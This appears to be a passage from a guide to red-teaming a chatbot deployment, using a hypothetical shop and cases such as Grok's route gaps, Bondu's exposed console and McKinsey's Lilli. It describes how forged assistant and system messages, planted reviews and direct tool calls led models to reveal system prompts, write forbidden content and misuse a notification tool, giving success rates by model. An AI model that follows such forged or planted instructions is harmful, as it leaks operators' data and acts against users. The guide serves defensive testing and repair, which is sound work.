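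The tester uses invented words because, when a harmful request is refused, she can't easily tell whether the filter or the model refused it. A nonsense word is harmless, so a block almost certainly came from the filter, and the shop's logs can confirm it. If the filter uses its own model instead of a list of terms, the tester can pick a mild message that the filter reliably rejects on the web page and try it several times on each route. Either method tests only whether the filter is there, since a filter that catches a nonsense word may still miss a real attack.

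The shop's testers find five routes and check four controls on each.

| Route | Authentication | Rate limit | Input filter | Output filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Mobile app | Works | Works | Works | Missing for old versions |
| Direct API call | Works | Missing | Works | Works |
| Staging host | Missing | Missing | Works | Missing |
| Partner integration | Checks the partner, not the customer | Works | Missing | Works |

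A test through the web page alone would cover four of the 20 cells and miss all seven gaps, which are on the other routes.

Each gap has an ordinary explanation. The rate limit is a client-side control, a pause that the page and the app impose between messages, so a direct API call avoids it. Old versions of the app use the old chat API, which has no output filter because the developers wrote it before they bought one. They turned the filter off on the staging host to see the model's raw answers, and they left out the login because they thought nobody outside the company knew the address. The parcel company promised to screen its customers' messages itself, so the shop doesn't screen them.

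Gaps can also combine. Someone who calls the old chat API directly, without the old app, avoids both the rate limit and the output filter, and no single row of the table shows this. The testers should therefore try the likely combinations. They should leave a cell blank if they couldn't test it, because readers will take anything else as a pass.

The best repair is usually to move the safeguards closer to the model. The shop could put both filters and the rate limit in one service, give that service the only key to the model, and make every route go through it. New routes would then get the same protection automatically. The service has to stop requests if a filter crashes, or a single fault would remove that filter from every route. Authentication still needs separate attention because customers and partners log in differently. The shop should also rerun the five requests after each release,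 which a short script can do.

### Grok in January 2026

One of the best-documented cases of uneven safeguards involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. People could ask Grok for images by mentioning its account in a public post on Musk's social network X, with an editing button there, or through Grok's own app and website. In late December 2025, X users began asking it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January. More than 20,000 appeared to depict children, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

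On 9 January, people who asked Grok for images in replies on X began getting a message that they needed a paid subscription. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported the same day that the standalone app still made images for people without one. TechSpot reported that the limit on X applied only to public replies to the chatbot, and that free users could still edit images on the desktop site. According to Tech Brew, journalists at The Verge found that the editing button worked on both desktop and mobile. A tester who checked only public replies would have concluded that the restriction worked.

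Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, made a related criticism in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). He argued that the new limit might help identify offenders afterwards but did not meaningfully restrict the model itself.

LexisNexis' *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) describes the stronger measures X announced on 14 January. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Only subscribers could create or edit images through the account. X would also stop all users of X and Grok from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear in places where such images are illegal. The wording matters to anyone testing the change because the first two measures concern the Grok account on X, and only the third mentions Grok's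 users generally.

Within days, nine reporters tested the new restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and told Grok that the people pictured hadn't consented or were vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. Yet Grok's public account on X was no longer producing as many of these images, as Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* noted. Checking only the public posts would have made the restrictions seem much more effective than they were.

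The 82% applies to prompts that reporters wrote to test the limits, so it isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. A red team could have extended this method by sending each of the 55 prompts through the Grok account, the editing button, the app and the website, and comparing the 220 results. Like the reporters, its members should use their own photographs, after taking legal advice, and they should never test with pictures of children.

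Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. On 12 January the UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, but its powers did not cover every route to Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom could therefore investigate Grok's images on X but not the creation of illegal images in the standalone service, where it could only ask for changes. By its October update, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law. It also reported that xAI had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January, and had later blocked people at UK internet addresses from using its image generator for pornography.

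The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January, and it was still pending in December when Vergnolle (2026) discussed it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. She found that X and xAI offered Grok in three variants, and argues that X should have assessed it because it was either part of X's service or a related system. She worries that such assessments will achieve little if platforms can choose which services to leave out. A red team has the same problem if it accepts the operator's list of routes to the model, because the operator may omit some.

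Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, announcing in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards (*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported that the companies disagreed with the conclusions, though xAI accepted some of the recommendations.

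In November, Virginia and Oregon sued. According to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026), Virginia's complaint alleges that the January paywall left the standalone app and website able to produce even more graphic images. Virginia also claims that X misled consumers about its mid-January restrictions, because people could still make the images through those other routes. The company maintains that it acted promptly once it learned of the misuse. If Virginia's argument succeeds, announcing a safeguard that covers only some routes could breach consumer law as well as being a security fault.

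### Missing safeguards and deliberate differences

A difference between two routes can be justified. An image in a public reply reaches other people at once, while one made in an app stays with the person who requested it until she shares it, so a stricter rule for public replies would make sense if publication were the only harm. But making a sexualised picture of a real person without consent is also a harm, and on 6 February it became an offence in the UK. The company's own position covers both routes. International Business Times UK quotes its statement that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place "on X or in Grok". By that standard, a route that still produced them lacked a safeguard.

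Testers can apply the same reasoning to any product. They should first ask what rule the operator says it follows, then whether that rule is meant to cover the route in question. If the operator says a difference is deliberate, it should be able to produce a record from before the test showing who made that decision and why. Otherwise, the operator can too easily explain away a finding.

For the shop, the parcel company's missing input filter passes this check because the contract makes the partner responsible for screening. The testers should then find out, with the partner's permission, whether it actually screens the input. The staging host fails because nobody decided that strangers should be able to use it. The old app is less obvious, because a manager did decide to keep the old chat API running for customers with old phones, but nobody told her that it had no output filter. The testers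 should report the missing filter as a missing safeguard.

### When a route may have weaker safeguards

The strongest case for a weaker filter is a developer API for vetted customers. Suppose the shop sells in bulk to 30 businesses, whose own software asks the chatbot about deliveries. The output filter removes street addresses from answers, which is a minor nuisance for a person reading a web page but breaks software that needs the address to plan a delivery. The shop knows who these businesses are and has contracts with them, so it could reasonably let them receive addresses for their own orders if it replaces the filter with other safeguards. It could give each business a key that works only for that business's orders, log every request, and cancel a key the same day if something looks wrong.

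This depends on how well the shop vets its customers, and payment alone is weak vetting. When xAI limited image requests to subscribers, Ajder told Nolan that people could easily give false details and use temporary payment methods. Ashley St. Clair, who was targeted with the images, said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified.

Vetting also covers only the business that signs the contract. If one of the 30 puts the chatbot on a public page, unvetted visitors get the weaker safeguards. Keys leak too, and Intruder's scan found chatbot software that displayed its owners' keys in plain text. The shop should therefore relax only the safeguard that gets in business customers' way. These customers don't need to see other people's orders, so the check on who owns an order should be as strict for them as for everyone else.

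The testers should then attack the vetting. They can apply for a developer key with an ordinary customer account and see whether anyone checks the application. They can also try a cancelled key and use one business's key to request another's orders. With the business customers' permission, they can search the code of those customers' public pages for working keys. If an ordinary customer can get a key in ten minutes, the developer API is effectively a public route and needs the same filters as the web page.

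## Testing controls and conversation data held by the client

Developers leave other controls to the customer's device besides the shop's rate limit. A chat request may name the model to use, contain instructions for it, and include a record of the conversation so far. The testers need to find out which of these the server uses without checking them.

### What the server should decide

A tester starts with a recording of an ordinary request, changes one part, sends it again and looks at what the server does.

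| Decision | What the tester asks | Server behaviour that counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Length and content checks | Do they apply to a message that never went through the page? | Checks the whole request itself before calling the model |
| Choice of model | What happens if the request names another model? | Ignores the name, or checks it against a list for that account |
| System prompt | Can the request replace the shop's instructions or add to them? | Supplies its own instructions and accepts none from the client |
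| Message roles | What happens if the request labels a message as system, assistant or tool? | Rejects the message, or treats all text from the client as the user's |
| Earlier turns | Will the chatbot accept a reply that it never gave? | Uses its own record, or rejects an altered history |
| Tool settings | Can the request switch on a tool, redefine it or fill in its details? | Takes the tools and permissions from the customer's account |

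A length check can pass a simple test even if it counts only the characters in the new message. A customer can then put a short question after 200 pages of invented conversation, and the shop will pay for the model to read it all. If the shop's key works for several models and the server passes on any model name it receives, a customer can also pick the most expensive model, or an old one that is easier to jailbreak.

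The tester should also read what the server sends back. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made chatbots that businesses add to their websites. Four plugins exposed the site owner's system prompt in plain text. The most widely used one revealed which tools a chatbot had and the raw results those tools returned. In the shop's case, a raw order record might include a phone number that the chatbot's answer leaves out.

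A tester can check whether the server accepts edits to earlier turns without using harmful content. Suppose the chatbot has recommended a kettle. The tester changes the kettle's name to an invented word in her copy of the conversation, then asks the chatbot which kettle it recommended. If the chatbot repeats the invented word, the server has accepted her edit.

An error message doesn't always mean the shop's server passed the test, because the error may come from the AI company. Kaya and colleagues found that the Anthropic and Google models in their study accepted only one system message. When an attacker added another, the plugin usually returned the AI company's error without having checked the request itself. The same request could succeed if the website's owner later switched to a model that accepts extra system messages. The tester should therefore ask the developers for a log of what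 the server sent to the model. If the log contains the forged message, the server has failed the test, even if the chatbot ignored the message.

### Forged conversations on live websites

Like the shop, many websites store the conversation on the visitor's device. Kaya and colleagues found their 17 plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 archive of the web. Three plugins kept one connection open throughout a chat, which preserved the conversation. The other 14 used separate requests, and eight of those sent some or all of the history from the visitor's browser each time. None of the eight verified the history, so a visitor could forge the chatbot's earlier replies in all eight and system messages in seven.

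About 8,000 of the websites used one of these eight plugins, but some of their chatbots no longer worked. When the researchers checked 200 sites from the full list by hand, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

They then tried to obtain the system prompts of 300 live chatbots, all using the most popular plugin. Only 1% disclosed the prompt when simply asked, but 56% did so after a forged system message and 55% after a forged assistant message. In total, 219 chatbots (73%) disclosed their prompts, so each kind of forgery worked on some chatbots where the other had failed. A tester who tries only one of them could miss about a quarter of the chatbots that would disclose their prompts.

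The researchers had no original prompts to compare with the answers, so they counted an answer as a success if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. A model could invent such sentences, but 76% of the collected prompts closely matched known templates, so most were probably not invented.

The increase from 1% to 55% also overstates the effect of the forged roles, because the forged messages included a pretext for revealing the model's instructions and the plain request did not. To separate the effect of the role from that of the wording, the researchers had to send the same wording under different roles.

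### The same words under a different role

Kaya and colleagues did this with their own copy of a chatbot for a company that sells water bottles. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and gave the attacker three goals: get the system prompt, make the chatbot write code, and misuse a tool that sends notifications to staff. They put the attack in an ordinary user message, a forged assistant message or, for OpenAI's five models only, a forged system message. They ran each combination ten times.

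They also varied the system prompt. The loosest version told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent but set no strict limits on unrelated tasks. A firmer one forbade unrelated tasks, and the firmest named coding as an example. These are the average success rates across all 11 models for the loosest and firmest prompts:

| Attacker's goal | Loosest prompt, user message | Loosest prompt, forged assistant message | Firmest prompt, user message | Firmest prompt, forged assistant message |
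|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the system prompt | 28% | 41% | 1% | 42% |
| Get computer code | 10% | 59% | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 37% | 48% | 37% | 71% |

With the firmest prompt, attackers who could send only user messages almost never got the system prompt or any code. When they could forge an assistant message, they got the system prompt in 42% of runs. Forging system messages worked even better on OpenAI's models, where attackers got the system prompt in 60% of runs and code in 24%.

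The researchers attribute this to how developers train models to respect message roles. The training examples show users trying to override the system prompt, and the model learns to refuse. An attacker who changes the role label on a message creates a case the training didn't cover, and also gives the instruction the authority of the new role.

Firmer prompts reduced the coding attacks but did nothing to prevent misuse of the notification tool. The tool was supposed to post in one staff channel when a visitor mentioned certain topics, but the attack made it post the attacker's web address in a channel that the whole organisation could read. The prompts probably failed here because they restricted which tasks the chatbot could take on, and sending notifications was already one of its tasks. The attack changed only where the notification went and what it contained.

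When the researchers rewrote the tool's instructions to allow only the configured channel and topics, attack success fell by 40–75%. A check on the server would be more reliable. The correct channel never changes, so the server can fill it in and ignore any channel the model supplies.

Models also varied widely around the 37% average for tool misuse. With the firmest prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku and all three Gemini models sent the attacker's notification in every run, even when the attacker used an ordinary user message. The other seven models sent it in one of 70 runs with a user message. Claude Sonnet 4, one of those seven, never sent it in response to a user message, but did so in all ten runs when the attacker forged an assistant message. An operator who had tested only through the chat window would have thought Sonnet 4 safe against this attack.

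These were simple attacks on one simulated shop, and a determined attacker would probably do better. Ten runs per combination are too few to distinguish a model that never fails from one that occasionally does.

### What the logs missed and who fixed the fault

None of the eight vulnerable plugins showed the forged messages in the dashboard that website owners use. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when an attacker had deleted or replaced it, and they left out system messages. For three of the plugins, website owners could find the forged messages in the AI company's logs.

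The shop's staff dashboard should record what the server sent to the model and mark any history that came from a customer's device. Otherwise, even if the model behaves correctly, a customer could forge a chat in which the chatbot promises her a refund, and a support worker might read it on the dashboard and honour the promise.

Kaya and colleagues told the eight vendors about the fault in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The vendor of the most popular plugin, which was on about half of the 8,000 websites, moved the conversation to its own servers by December. The vendor of the second most popular plugin said some customers' workflows depended on changing messages. Its plugin remained vulnerable but began to log a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six vendors had not fixed the fault by the time the researchers published their paper.

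### Forged history and safety training

Kaya and colleagues mostly tested rules that a website's owner had set. In *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) of Microsoft asked whether forged conversation history could also defeat the safety training that a model's developer provides. They altered the conversation so that the model appeared to have already been cooperating with a forbidden request. They needed no elaborate wording or automated search for phrases that work, because the products they had in mind rely on the client to supply the history.

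The researchers tried 11 forbidden tasks on 18 models, including several from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tasks ranged from a rant full of swearing to instructions for making weapons. The researchers made up to five attempts at each task on each model and checked every answer by hand. They counted a model as vulnerable on a task if one attempt succeeded. Sixteen models produced forbidden material for at least some tasks, and the other two, both Llama 2 models, refused all 11. The two newer Llama 3.1 models produced it for every task, and OpenAI's o1 did so for six.

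The best-of-five rule makes the models look more vulnerable than a per-attempt rate would, though Russinovich and Salem report that most successes came on the first try. A bigger weakness is that they give no results for the same requests without a forged history, and some models might have written the profane rant anyway. The study therefore shows that the method worked on many models, but not how much of the success came from the forgery.

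They also tested models rather than finished products. The shop's input filter reads only the newest message, so a forged history would have the further advantage of reaching the model unfiltered.

### Newer models and changes to the APIs

AI companies have since replaced most of the models in both studies. The most similar newer test is in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), a preprint about false statements that an attacker plants in a conversation. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite accepted planted statements worded as instructions in 94.0% of cases and GLM-4.5-Air in 84.2%, while GPT-5.4 Mini resisted. This attack differs from rewriting an earlier reply, and accepting a false fact is less serious than giving weapons advice. Still, the gap between models is as wide as in Kaya's study, so the shop can't assume that a recent model will protect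 it.

Changes to the providers' APIs matter as much as changes to the models. Developers can now add system messages partway through a conversation with several of Anthropic's newer models, and these messages have the same authority as the original system prompt. This lets developers change the instructions during a long task, but it also makes a product that lets customers choose message roles more exposed on these models than on the ones in Kaya's study, which rejected extra system messages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a beta feature also lets developers define a tool inside such a message. The shop's testers should therefore repeat the role test whenever the shop changes models.

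Another change helps the shop. Some of Anthropic's models return "thinking blocks", which contain the model's reasoning, and developers send them back with the next request. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, returns an error if someone edits an earlier message and then sends back a thinking block from a later turn. On some models, developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead.

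This check catches some altered histories, but the shop shouldn't rely on it. It applies to requests that include thinking blocks, and Anthropic still allows developers to write earlier assistant messages themselves.

### Why developers may write history and customers shouldn't

A vendor might reply that none of this is a fault, since the AI companies deliberately let developers write earlier turns. The customers' workflows that the plugin vendor mentioned probably do exist.

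But the AI provider gives this power to developers with paid accounts and expects them to decide what the model reads. If the shop's server forwards whatever conversation history it receives, the shop has given the same power to all 200,000 of its customers. The fault is in the shop's server, and the shop can fix it without any change to the provider's API.

The objection still helps testers judge how much a forgery matters. A customer can open her own developer account and write any conversation history she likes, so she gains little by forging one to get a rude poem from the shop's chatbot, though the shop pays for the poem and it appears under the shop's name. Her own account would not give her the shop's order-lookup tool, so the testers should spend most of their time on forgeries that could affect orders, refunds or other customers.

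Some products should let users edit conversation history freely. For example, developers need to do this in a workbench where they try out prompts with their own API keys. The tester should check whose permissions and money an edited conversation uses. If both belong to the person editing it, there may be nothing to fix.

### Keeping the history on the server

The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the shop's server. The device then sends only the new message and a conversation identifier, and the server looks up the earlier turns. The customer can't rewrite those turns because she no longer supplies them. The server must also check that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer. Otherwise, someone who obtains another customer's conversation identifier could continue that chat.

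Russinovich and Salem warn that storing every user's history could be expensive. That may be true for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the shop has far fewer. One 20-kilobyte conversation from every customer would total 4 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The privacy work is likely to cost more than the storage. The shop would need to decide how long to keep chats, who may read them, and how to delete them when a customer asks.

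The AI company can hold the history instead, but with Anthropic's five-minute limit, a customer who went to find her order number could lose the conversation, so the shop would still need its own copy.

### Setting the roles on the server

The server should also assign the role of every message. It should treat all text from the customer's device as a user message, whatever label came with it. It should add the system prompt itself and label a reply as the assistant's only if the model produced it.

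Checking the role label alone may not be enough. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that Anthropic's API places tool results inside user messages, as specially marked blocks. A customer limited to user messages could still forge an order record if the server accepts such blocks from her. The shop should accept only plain text from the device and build the structured message itself.

Servers can mislabel text without an attacker's help. Seven of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined placed text from the website, including customer reviews, in system messages. The researchers tested this with a planted review that told the chatbot to search for a rival brand and show the results. The attack succeeded in 28–41% of runs, depending on the other settings, when the server added the review to the system prompt, and in 6–13% when it labelled the review as a tool result. The shop should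 therefore give the manufacturers' help articles the tool role.

Even after the roles are fixed, a customer can still attack the chatbot through her own messages. Those messages alone led to tool misuse in 37% of runs, so the order-lookup tool needs its permission check whichever repair the shop chooses.

### Signing the history

If the shop wants to keep conversations on the customer's device, it can sign them. The customer can still read her copy, but the server can detect any change she makes. Russinovich and Salem recommend this as an alternative to storing everything on the server, as do Kaya and colleagues.

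A suitable method is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a program calculates from some data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can realistically produce the right tag for altered data. The server calculates a tag for each message:

- tᵢ = MAC(K; s, i, rᵢ, cᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

Here K is the secret key, which never leaves the server, and s is the session identifier, which the server ties to the customer's login. The message has position i in the conversation, role rᵢ and content cᵢ. The last item, tᵢ₋₁, is the tag of the previous message, and t₀ is a fixed starting value. The server must encode the items so that it's clear where each one ends, or two different messages could produce the same input.

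Suppose a customer asks about an order. The server gives her message the user role and calculates t₁. The model answers, and the server gives the answer the assistant role, calculates t₂, and sends the answer and t₂ to her device. When she writes again, the device returns the first two messages with t₂. The server recalculates both tags from the returned messages and compares the new t₂ with the returned one. If they match, it adds her new message and calls the model. Otherwise, it rejects the request and logs the attempt.

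If she changes the chatbot's answer before sending it back, the server calculates a different t₂, and she can't work out the new one without K. Including the role prevents her from presenting her own words as the chatbot's, and including the session prevents her from copying in a reply from another chat. The server can use the position and the previous tag to detect any message that she moves, inserts or removes from the middle. Because each tag depends on the one before, the device needs to return only the latest tag.

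The server must calculate tags only for messages it has just received from the customer or produced itself, such as the chatbot's greeting and the results of order lookups. If it calculated tags for whatever history a device first presented, any forged messages in that history would pass as genuine.

### What signing can't stop

A customer can still remove messages from the end. After ten messages, she can return only the first four with t₄, which was a valid tag when the server issued it. She could ask the same question repeatedly this way until the model gives the answer she wants, then continue from there.

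To prevent this, the server can store the latest position and tag for each session and reject anything older. This takes far less space than storing the conversation. Giovanny and colleagues tested a similar design, in which the server stores a fingerprint of the history after each turn and checks the history against it before the next. It detected all 126 altered histories with each of two models and raised no false alarms. The mathematics practically guarantees that result, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked. The comparison with other defences is more informative. Four methods designed to spot prompt injection caught only 10% of the altered histories and flagged 35–50% of clean sessions.

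Rejecting every older tag causes problems if customers can edit a question or ask for a new answer, because both features return to an earlier point in the conversation. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, solve this by treating a conversation as a tree. Each exchange records the one it follows, so an edited question starts a new branch and the old branch stays intact. They designed the system for courts and auditors, who need to check records independently, so both the user and the server sign them. In their Python prototype, the main operations took a few milliseconds at most, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage for 21 kilobytes of text.

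The shop could allow branches in the same way, by calculating each new message's tag from the tag of the message it follows. Customers could then retry a question, so the server should count each retry towards the rate limit.

A valid tag also doesn't show that the content is true or safe. If the chatbot invents a refund policy, the server signs it. The server also signs the conversation when a customer persuades the model over several unaltered turns, or when a manufacturer hides an instruction in a manual. Giovanny and colleagues also split false claims into pieces that looked harmless individually, and their checks flagged none of the 120 sessions. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that text inside a single user message can imitate earlier turns. The server would sign that message as genuine, so it has to prevent customers' text from being interpreted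 as the markers that separate messages.

Old versions of the shop's app can't return a tag. If the server accepts unsigned history from them, an attacker can pretend to be using one. The shop could instead use only the newest message from those versions, so customers who haven't updated would have to repeat their order number but could still get help. The testers should then repeat the invented-kettle test through both the old and new chat APIs.

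## Testing the APIs and data stores behind the model

A customer who can no longer forge the conversation can still send requests to the shop's server, which has access to the order database, the help articles, the system prompt and, if the shop now stores conversations itself, every customer's chats. Testers can examine most of this with methods that predate LLMs. The model complicates testing because it makes its own requests and reads from stores that an attacker may be able to change.

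### The order of the tests

An API consists of endpoints, addresses that each accept one kind of request, such as "send a chat message" or "fetch an order". For each endpoint on their list, the testers ask four questions:

1. **Does it require a login?** The tester repeats a working request without her login, then with an expired one.
2. **May this user see this record?** She logs in to one test account and asks for something that belongs to the other.
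3. **Does the server handle input safely?** She sends harmless but awkward input, such as a surname with an apostrophe, and checks whether the server mistakes any of it for a command.
4. **Does the server limit use and cost?** She sends a short burst of requests and one very long request, having agreed the size of both with the shop.

Testing in this order saves work. Without a login, the server can't check whether the person making a request owns the record they ask for, so an endpoint with no login usually has unchecked access to records too. Unsafe input handling is more dangerous where strangers can reach it, so the testers should know which endpoints are open before they spend hours testing for it. Tests of limits come last because they may slow down a service that the other tests need.

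The tester should try every action an endpoint allows. Developers sometimes check that a customer owns an order when she reads it but forget to check when she changes its delivery address.

### When a login proves too little

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorisation determines what that person may do. A product can authenticate users correctly and still have serious authorisation flaws.

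Bondu sells a stuffed toy that talks to children using commercial LLMs. In January 2026 a neighbour asked Joseph Thacker, a security researcher, whether the toy was safe. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes how a colleague found a Bondu web address with a Google login button. The button led to the company's administration console, which the two men had assumed was a page for parents. The console admitted anyone with a Google account, because Bondu's server relied on Google to confirm who users were and did not check whether they worked for Bondu.

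The console contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy, along with the children's names, birth dates and family details. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports more than 50,000 chat logs. The researchers could also have restarted the toys or updated their software. Because of a separate fault, the API returned a child's profile to anyone who guessed the child's ID number.

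Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after it received the full report and fixed both faults by the next day. Its engineers then reviewed the rest of the API and found a few more missing permission checks. Thacker reports that the company's logs showed no unauthorised access except his and his colleague's.

Bondu's server adds each child's profile and earlier conversations to the toy's prompt. Thacker doesn't report being able to edit a profile, and he found no way to change the toy's answers during a live session. But a fault that let a stranger edit profiles would also have let them write part of the toy's prompt.

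The shop's staff dashboard needs the same test. A tester should try to open it with a customer account, a manufacturer account and a former employee's account. The server should refuse all three, even though each person can prove who they are.

### Testing the order-lookup tool without the model

The Bondu profile fault is called broken object-level authorisation, or insecure direct object reference (IDOR) in older guides. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, defines it as accepting an identifier and returning the record without checking that the caller may see it. Hunt, in *How to track your kids and other peoples kids*, illustrates it with a web address for finding a child's location, where an attacker can locate another child just by changing the child's number from 27 to 28.

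The shop's order-lookup tool has the same fault. It takes an order number and returns the order, and its developers assumed the caller would ask only for orders it was entitled to see. The caller is the model, so they added a sentence to the system prompt: "Look up only orders that belong to the customer you are talking to."

A tester could test this through the chat window by logging in as one test customer and asking for the other's order. If the model made the forbidden request once in 50 tries, she could report a failure rate of 2%, but only for that wording and that model.

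OWASP AI Exchange recommends sending requests directly to the layer that is supposed to check tool calls, bypassing the model. The shop's developers set this up on a staging copy filled with invented orders. The tester uses customer A's login to request customer B's order from the tool, and the tool returns it. This single request shows that the server doesn't check who owns an order, which rewording the system prompt can't fix.

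The rule in the prompt fails this test because it only influenced what the model was likely to write. The tool doesn't read the system prompt, so the rule has no effect when the tester calls the tool without the model.

Testing the tool directly is fair even though customers can only reach it through the model, because the model isn't a dependable barrier. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output, and that it will reveal any private information in that input. On that assumption, the model could request any order number, so the red team needs to find out how the tool would respond.

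The objection has some merit when the shop is deciding how urgently to repair the fault. After the direct test, the tester should return to the chat window and check whether a customer can get the model to make the forbidden request, and how easily. This helps to show who could use the fault that the direct test found.

### Repairing the prompt or the server

After reading the finding, the shop could write a firmer prompt or add a check to the server. Changing the prompt is tempting because it takes five minutes and needs no new code.

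| Test | After a firmer prompt | After a server check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A's login, customer B's order, sent directly to the tool | Returns the order | Returns "not found" |
| The same request through the chat window | The model usually refuses | Returns "not found" if the model asks |
| A hidden instruction in a manual asks for B's order | Depends on the wording and the model | Returns "not found" if the model asks |
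| The shop changes to another model | Needs testing again | Gives the same result |

With the server check, the model supplies only the order number n, and the server takes the customer's identity c from her login. If O is the set of all orders, the tool returns:

- R = {o ∈ O : number(o) = n and owner(o) = c}

Every order in R belongs to c, whatever value n has. An attacker who completely controls the model still controls only n, so they can't use the tool to get another customer's order. The tool should also give the same "not found" answer whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else. Otherwise, a customer could learn which order numbers are real.

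Some customers check out as guests and have no login, so the server has no customer ID to use. The order number would be a poor password because the shop's order numbers run in sequence and anyone can guess them. The shop could email a one-time code to the address on the order and, once the customer enters it, let the tool return only that order for the next ten minutes.

Tools that call another company's system need extra care. If the chatbot gets delivery dates from the parcel company, it may use one account for all the shop's customers, so the parcel company can't tell which customer is asking. The shop's server must check that the customer owns the order before it sends the request.

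Even with the server check, a hidden instruction in a manual could make the model look up the current customer's order and misuse it, because the check allows access to orders she is entitled to see. If the shop later adds a tool for cancelling orders, the server should require her to confirm each cancellation with a button that the model can't press.

### Searching the help articles as different users

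All the help articles are currently public. Suppose the shop adds internal guidance for its support staff to the same collection, including the amount below which they refund customers without asking questions.

The tester should query the search system directly with a customer's login and look at the passages that come back. OWASP AI Exchange counts it as a failure if the search returns a passage the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model then leaves it out of its answer. By then, the passage is already in a prompt that the customer can influence. The search system should therefore apply the original document's permissions before it returns anything.

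If a staff member deletes an article or makes it private, the search system may keep its own copy, so the tester should search for the article again afterwards. Many search systems also store each passage as a list of numbers representing its meaning. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing whether someone who obtained these lists could reconstruct the text. Until the shop knows whether this is possible, it should protect a backup of the lists as carefully as the articles.

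### When input becomes a command

The order database accepts commands in SQL, a language for reading and changing data. If a program builds a command by pasting in a customer's text, the customer may be able to type something that changes the command, which is called SQL injection. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the customer's text separately, so the database treats the text only as a value to look up.

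A tester can look for the fault without extracting any data. If a surname with an apostrophe produces a database error, the program has probably pasted the name into a command. She should stop there, show the developers the error and read the code with them. That is usually quicker than attacking the endpoint and puts no data at risk.

Uploaded files are also input. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a generative AI product for processing video that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling program. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to addresses inside the company's network that the attacker couldn't reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery. The attack did not involve the model, and a tester who only typed prompts would not have found the flaw.

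The product team updated FFmpeg, which removed the known fault, and moved the program into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation will also limit the damage from faults in FFmpeg that nobody has found yet. The shop should do the same if it ever lets customers send the chatbot photographs of damaged goods.

### McKinsey's Lilli

The best-known case of SQL injection in an AI product involves Lilli, an internal chatbot that staff at the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's research and work on strategy for clients. In February 2026, CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, used an AI agent to test Lilli from the open internet.

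Most of the technical account comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which did not require a login. One of these saved users' searches in a database. Each request contained values, such as the words of a search, and field names that labelled them. Lilli's developers had parameterised the values, but the program inserted the field names directly into the SQL command. Database error messages repeated parts of the command, and after 15 attempts the agent began to receive live data. CodeWall says the agent could read and write the entire production database within two hours.

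This variant is easy to miss because parameterised queries don't protect field names, as D'Angelo explains. Developers can fix it by comparing every field name with a fixed list and rejecting any that isn't on it. CodeWall reports that ZAP, a widely used scanner, did not detect the fault. The company's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed it for more than two years. Price is the only source for that claim, but Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, agrees that most testing tools concentrate on values. A clean scan is therefore poor evidence that an endpoint is safe, and the shop's testers should ask the developers how the server uses field names.

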